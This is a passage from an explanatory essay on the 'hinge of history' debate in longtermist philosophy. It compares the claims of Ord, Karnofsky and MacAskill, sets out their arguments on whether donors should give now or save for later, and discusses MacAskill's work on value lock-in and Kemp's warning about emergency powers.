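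Likewise, neither Ord's claim nor Karnofsky's implies the other. The peaceful constitution makes Karnofsky's true and Ord's false, and three equally dangerous centuries can make Ord's true and Karnofsky's false. Someone can therefore consistently give Ord's account a probability of three in four, Karnofsky's human sense one in three and HH less than one in a hundred.

### What "one of the most" leaves out

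People who doubt that a time is "the most" important often say instead that it is "one of the most" important. If history is long, this is a much weaker claim. If humanity lasts for a billion years, there will be 10 million centuries, and 100,000 of them will be in the top 1 per cent. Every century from the first cities to the year 90,000 could be among them.

Under the weaker wording, claims about different centuries are also compatible. If Karnofsky says that this century is the most important and somebody else says that the 23rd is, at least one of them is wrong. If each says only that their century is one of the most important, both may be right, and evidence for one view no longer counts against the other. The phrase "disproportionate influence" in the EA Forum's definition of the hinge fits all three invented centuries, although they differ in almost every way that matters to a donor.

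For many decisions the loss is harmless. In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) assess six definitions of the hinge from philosophers, futurists and activists, and propose their own based on decision theory. They ask whether each definition centres on human agency, is relevant to decisions and has implications for resources. None fully meets all three criteria. They conclude that existential risks can justify strong action even if the present is not the most critical time in history, and that discussing specific risks and decisions would be more productive.

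That seems right for someone choosing what to work on. In the invented example, an engineer who can make the 21st century's weapons safer has an excellent reason to do so, whatever happens in the 22nd. But the difference between "one of the most" and "the most" still matters to a donor who can wait. The 21st century is one of the three most influential in that example, but after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, she would do 2.7 times as much good on average by leaving her money to the 22nd. Even if the fund never grew, she should save as long as it had a better than 37 per cent chance of reaching her successors intact.

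A patient donor cannot send money to the past, so comparisons with past times are useful to her mainly as evidence about the future. MacAskill suggests that if the founding of the world religions turned out to have been especially influential, we might expect the same of future periods in which new ideologies form. The donor would then have some idea of what to wait for.

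## Why people accept one claim and reject another

Someone can consistently accept Ord's claim and reject HH, because neither claim implies the other. People hold different combinations of these views for several reasons. Some use the same name, such as "the hinge of history", for different claims. Others mean the same thing but weigh the evidence differently, for example on whether existential risk will fall. Others agree on most of the facts but are answering different practical questions, such as whether to spend money now, which risks to work on, or how to get people's attention.

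Many pairs of people differ in more than one of these ways, but usually one matters most.

| People | Main source of disagreement | What divides them |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit and MacAskill | Different claims | Parfit means a dangerous few centuries, while HH is about how much good individuals can do |
| Mogensen and MacAskill | Different claims | Whether HH is what believers in the hinge have in mind |
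| Ord and Karnofsky | Different claims | Ord means a high level of risk, Karnofsky a last chance for humans to shape what comes after them |
| Ord and Thorstad | Evidence | Whether risk will fall soon and by a large factor |
| Ord and MacAskill | Evidence in 2019, now also a practical question | The right prior, and how much effort to spend on anything besides existential risk |
| Karnofsky and MacAskill | Evidence in 2019, now mostly different claims | At first how far to trust forecasts of radical change, now which kind of importance is at issue |
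| Karnofsky and Trammell | Practical question | What to wait for, and for how long |

### Unusual, but probably not the most influential

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential century at 0.1 to 1 per cent, far below the 30 per cent or more that he thought many other longtermists would give. He started from a prior of about one in 100,000 and raised it between a hundredfold and a thousandfold because he agreed that the present is unusual. People today live early in history, on a single planet, and during very fast growth.

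He was not sure the gap should change what anyone does. He found it plausible that longtermists should put significant resources into the work that would be best if this were the most influential time, whether they gave that a probability of 30 per cent or 0.1 per cent, since a small chance can be enough when the stakes are this high. He expected the probability to matter mainly for how longtermists divide their resources between reducing risks now and what he called "buck-passing", which means saving money or building a movement so that later people can do more.

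MacAskill also wanted to separate longtermism from the belief that the present is exceptional. He pointed out that someone who was certain that nothing we do directly today will last could still be a longtermist, because she could leave her money to people with better opportunities.

Whether someone should trust later generations to use resources well depends partly on what she thinks morality is. MacAskill leans towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, so he expects later generations to understand better than we do what is valuable. A simple subjectivist, who thinks that what is valuable depends on her own attitudes, has less reason to wait for them. MacAskill gives the example of the Victorians, who by their own values might have done better to act themselves, however ignorantly, than to leave their resources to us, though they could also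 have saved money in a foundation committed to Victorian values. A subjectivist should also be less surprised to find that her own time is special, since it may be the only time when anyone holds exactly her values. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether our time is the most influential.

Some months later, in *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, a session at a 2020 online conference, MacAskill said he had not changed his position much. He had moved a little towards the hinge claim because of the argument from fast growth, and he now took more seriously the possibility that growth would speed up from 3 per cent a year to 5 or 10 per cent. He regretted not putting more emphasis on how influential this *year* is. A donor has to compare this year with the next decade as well as with the next century. MacAskill thought a small donor should expect to spend most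 of her life waiting, and then commit everything when a good enough moment came.

So a person can believe that this century is pivotal and still have good reason not to give this year. If others hear only her advice about giving, they could easily conclude that she rejects the hinge of history claim.

### MacAskill's later work

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that values and institutions are still malleable but may not stay that way. He used a series of purges to illustrate how hard people try to make their own values and institutions permanent. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics.

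The English example also shows how often such attempts have failed. Mary could not control what her successor believed. MacAskill quotes this passage in *Persistent Path-Dependence* and argues that AI could remove such limits, and that permanent rule might begin before anyone has the technology to guarantee it. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

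To last indefinitely, a government would have to secure longer and longer terms of power, and each step would have to be more certain than the one before. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, the government would have only a 35 per cent chance of completing ten steps, which would take about 10,000 years. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could provide the increasing certainty, for example by letting rulers choose what the next generation wants.

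MacAskill's forecasts have changed more than his interest in lock-in. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Humanity's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that the combined mental work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much of the thinking as people do, total research effort will therefore grow much faster.

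Allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take about 10,000 times as much research effort. They project that research effort will increase at least ten billion times in the decade after AI matches people. That leaves a great deal of room for error, though the projection assumes that recent trends in AI broadly continue and that nobody agrees to slow down.

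To show why such rapid change would be hard to manage, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Inventions arrive ten times as fast, but people do not think any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a similar rush of decisions, which they describe as forks in the road, about new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

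MacAskill argued earlier that we should leave resources to people who will know more. The modern version of that idea is to leave our hardest problems to superintelligent AI that shares human aims. He and Moorhouse agree that many problems can wait for such help. But some will arrive before it does, and some solutions will no longer be possible by then. An agreement to share power, for example, may have to come before anyone knows who will have the most powerful AI. MacAskill's donor in 1600 would have lost little by leaving her money to us, because most of the future was still undecided when we received it, but a donor today cannot be as confident that this will still be true when her money is received.

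### What he has said about the hinge since

Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill about his old scepticism in a 2025 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded. MacAskill contrasted two ways of thinking about the future. People who take the "outside view" expect broad trends to continue and think it very unlikely that we live at a crucial moment. Those who take the "inside view" start from how particular things work, as people did in early 2020 when they saw coronavirus cases growing exponentially and concluded that normal life was about to stop.

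He had been informally comparing the two, and thought inside-view reasoning by certain people he knew had consistently done better. His examples were the pandemic, the date of the first vaccines, solar power and progress in AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become far better since he first wrote about it. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, do not share many of his current views.

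MacAskill wished he had kept a formal score, since people who rely on memory may forget the failures. The successes he mentions were also predictions that events could test within a few years. They are a good reason to listen to the same people about AI in the 2030s, but much weaker evidence about how our century ranks against millions of others that nobody has seen.

In the same answer, MacAskill said that the next five or ten years "really are a special time". He argued that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so progress towards AGI should be unusually fast while that growth lasts. This argument is about AI and does not establish how much good one person can do. The podcast's heading for this part of the conversation describes him as "wrong(ish)" about the hinge of history, but he did not use the word himself. He did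 not replace his estimate of 0.1 to 1 per cent, and he does not appear to have published a new figure since.

MacAskill has, however, made a strong claim about the importance of this century. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third before 2100. Variance measures how widely the possible results are spread around their average. If a coin toss decided whether the future would be wonderful or worthless, the variance would be large before the toss and zero afterwards. MacAskill thinks most of this reduction will come from events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

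If this century removes a third of the variance, two-thirds remain for all later centuries together, so at most one of them can be expected to remove more. Someone who believed this could easily accept Parfit's claim about the next few centuries. They would need further reasons to accept HH, because removing that third of the variance might depend on a few presidents and company heads, or on problems that thousands of people are already working on.

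MacAskill and Karnofsky now disagree less, for the same reason. MacAskill named Karnofsky as one of two people who had especially influenced his 2019 post, but at the time he wanted to defend the expectation that the future will continue the trends of the past. He now expects AI to break those trends, as Karnofsky does. HH still differs from Karnofsky's thesis mostly because it is about what one more person can do, while his thesis is about what everyone alive this century can do together.

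### Ord and MacAskill on which risks to work on

Ord and MacAskill disagreed in 2019 about the right prior. Only MacAskill's 1 per cent is about influence, so comparing it with Ord's later three-quarters greatly exaggerates their disagreement.

Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then take its time deciding what kind of future it wants, but MacAskill worries that people may settle much of that future along the way. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), he and Guive Assadi argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that anyone acting for the good of all should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

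Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5 per cent. If a future without the government is worth 100, the change in expected value is

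(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

The first part is the gain from avoiding extinction, and the second is the loss from a worse future. Only the first part counts under Maxipok, so it recommends the government.

Whether the government is worth having depends on how large a risk it removes. If it removed a risk of one in six, the gain would be about 17 and the loss still 5, so it would be clearly worthwhile. The gain would equal the loss at a risk of 5 per cent. Someone who accepts Ord's estimates will therefore accept many more sacrifices for safety than someone who thinks the danger is small, even if both count everything MacAskill and Assadi want counted.

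A defender of Maxipok could also say that 5 per cent is unrealistic. If most bad lock-ins would destroy nine-tenths of the future's value or more, they would count as existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would mean trying to prevent them. MacAskill and Assadi reply to arguments of this kind that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. Some might use their share well and others badly, which would leave the future's total value somewhere in between.

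MacAskill also gives extinction less weight than Parfit did. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. That leaves at most about a one in four chance that it would stay empty. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears. Parfit thought it fairly likely that there is no intelligent life elsewhere, so this part of the disagreement is about evidence, which is scarce.

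MacAskill was already leaning towards this view in 2020. He told the conference that the more he looked into it, the harder it seemed to kill everybody, whereas values could last for thousands of years. He cited research on ploughing, which takes a lot of upper-body strength. In societies that used ploughs, men therefore worked in the fields and women at home, while societies that used hoes divided the work more evenly. Researchers have found that the plough users' descendants still have less equal attitudes to women many centuries later. The results surprised MacAskill enough that he commissioned someone to check them.

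Ord and MacAskill describe the stakes of AI differently, but both descriptions give a donor reason to fund research on making AI safe. Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk. MacAskill prefers to say that AI could change what kind of civilisation there is, since machines that replaced us would probably build one of their own.

### Karnofsky and Trammell on waiting

Karnofsky ended the *Most important century* series in September 2021 with "Call to Vigilance", in which he asks readers to stay alert and put themselves in a position to help later, rather than to act at once. This fits his view that people can shape the century only if they understand it well enough, and that many well-meant actions could do harm. Someone who rushed to found a safer AI company, for instance, might only add another competitor to the race to develop AI.

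Trammell can accept that the stakes are very high now and still advise a donor to save, because he thinks high stakes do not guarantee good ways to spend the next pound. He makes an exception for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects, and the arrival of AI that automates science would surely be one. If Karnofsky's forecast is right, donors who followed Trammell's rule would spend when that crisis comes, or early enough to influence it.

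They differ more over how long a fund should be prepared to wait. If humans stop being the main force in events this century, a fund set up to spend its money in 2226 may find nothing useful to buy, or may no longer own anything. A moderate chance of that does not make saving pointless. If a donor gives it a probability of one in three, the expected growth of her fund over 200 years falls from about 17,000-fold to about 11,000-fold. The greater concern for her is that today's opportunities may vanish.

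MacAskill and Mia Taylor consider a much shorter wait in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note. They ask how much good people could do by preparing for AI that fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They call this "leverage" and keep it separate from how likely each date is.

MacAskill and Taylor estimate that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future will be 30 to 50 per cent better with a 2035 date than with a 2027 one, partly because a slower transition would make it less likely that a handful of people end up with most of the power. A researcher who could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. This weakens the argument that people who want to reduce the risk have the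 most leverage if the date is 2027 because the danger would be greater and few others would be ready.

They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can meet that standard, so these people should concentrate on the earlier date. Donors often cannot, because new organisations take time to hire and train people. Resources would also be about two to six times as large after eight years if they grew by 10 to 25 per cent a year, the range given for effective altruism's past growth. For other work on improving the future, they think leverage is probably highest if the date is more than ten years away.

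All three dates fall within the lifetimes of most people now alive. A donor who accepts HH could still save for a decade before giving, and a researcher she later funds could be right to start work today even while rejecting HH.

### Mogensen's position

Mogensen rejects both of MacAskill's arguments against the claim that we live at the hinge of history, but he does not say that the claim is true. Rejecting arguments against a claim is different from believing it, so counting him as a supporter is a misreading.

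Mogensen and MacAskill mostly disagree about which claim they are discussing, since HH assumes that humanity will survive, which Parfit thought was in doubt. But Mogensen says the hinge's supporters are even less clear than MacAskill about what they mean by importance, and he concludes that the debate needs clearer concepts before anything else.

### Kemp's warning about emergency powers

Fisher wrote in a 2020 BBC article that the purpose of the debate is to find out what societies should prioritise. In the same article, Luke Kemp, who researches catastrophic risks, warned that fear for humanity's future can be used to justify emergency powers. Kemp (2021) argued in *The 'Stomp Reflex'* that politicians have tended to seek more power in crises and were doing so again.

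A government that can claim more power because of a flood or an epidemic can claim much more because of a threat to everyone who will ever live. The phrase "hinge of history" could make this worse, because it implies that the moment is brief and ordinary checks are too slow, and a leader who wanted to stay in office would have a strong incentive to agree.

The danger of a belief does not show that it is false. A report of a fire in a crowded theatre can be true even if it would cause a stampede, and the staff then have to think about how to tell people. Kemp's warning is therefore about the practical question of how to draw attention to these risks without doing harm, and someone can accept it while believing any of the four claims. It does bear on the evidence in one respect, because a claim of extreme danger is weaker evidence when the people making it stand to gain power from the alarm.

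MacAskill's later work gives people who accept the hinge claim a reason to share Kemp's concern. He expects governments to want widespread surveillance during an intelligence explosion, partly to protect people from new weapons, and he fears that temporary control could become permanent. His scenario of lock-in escape velocity begins with a ten-year emergency government. On his view, adopting emergency powers could be one of the decisions that make this century important.
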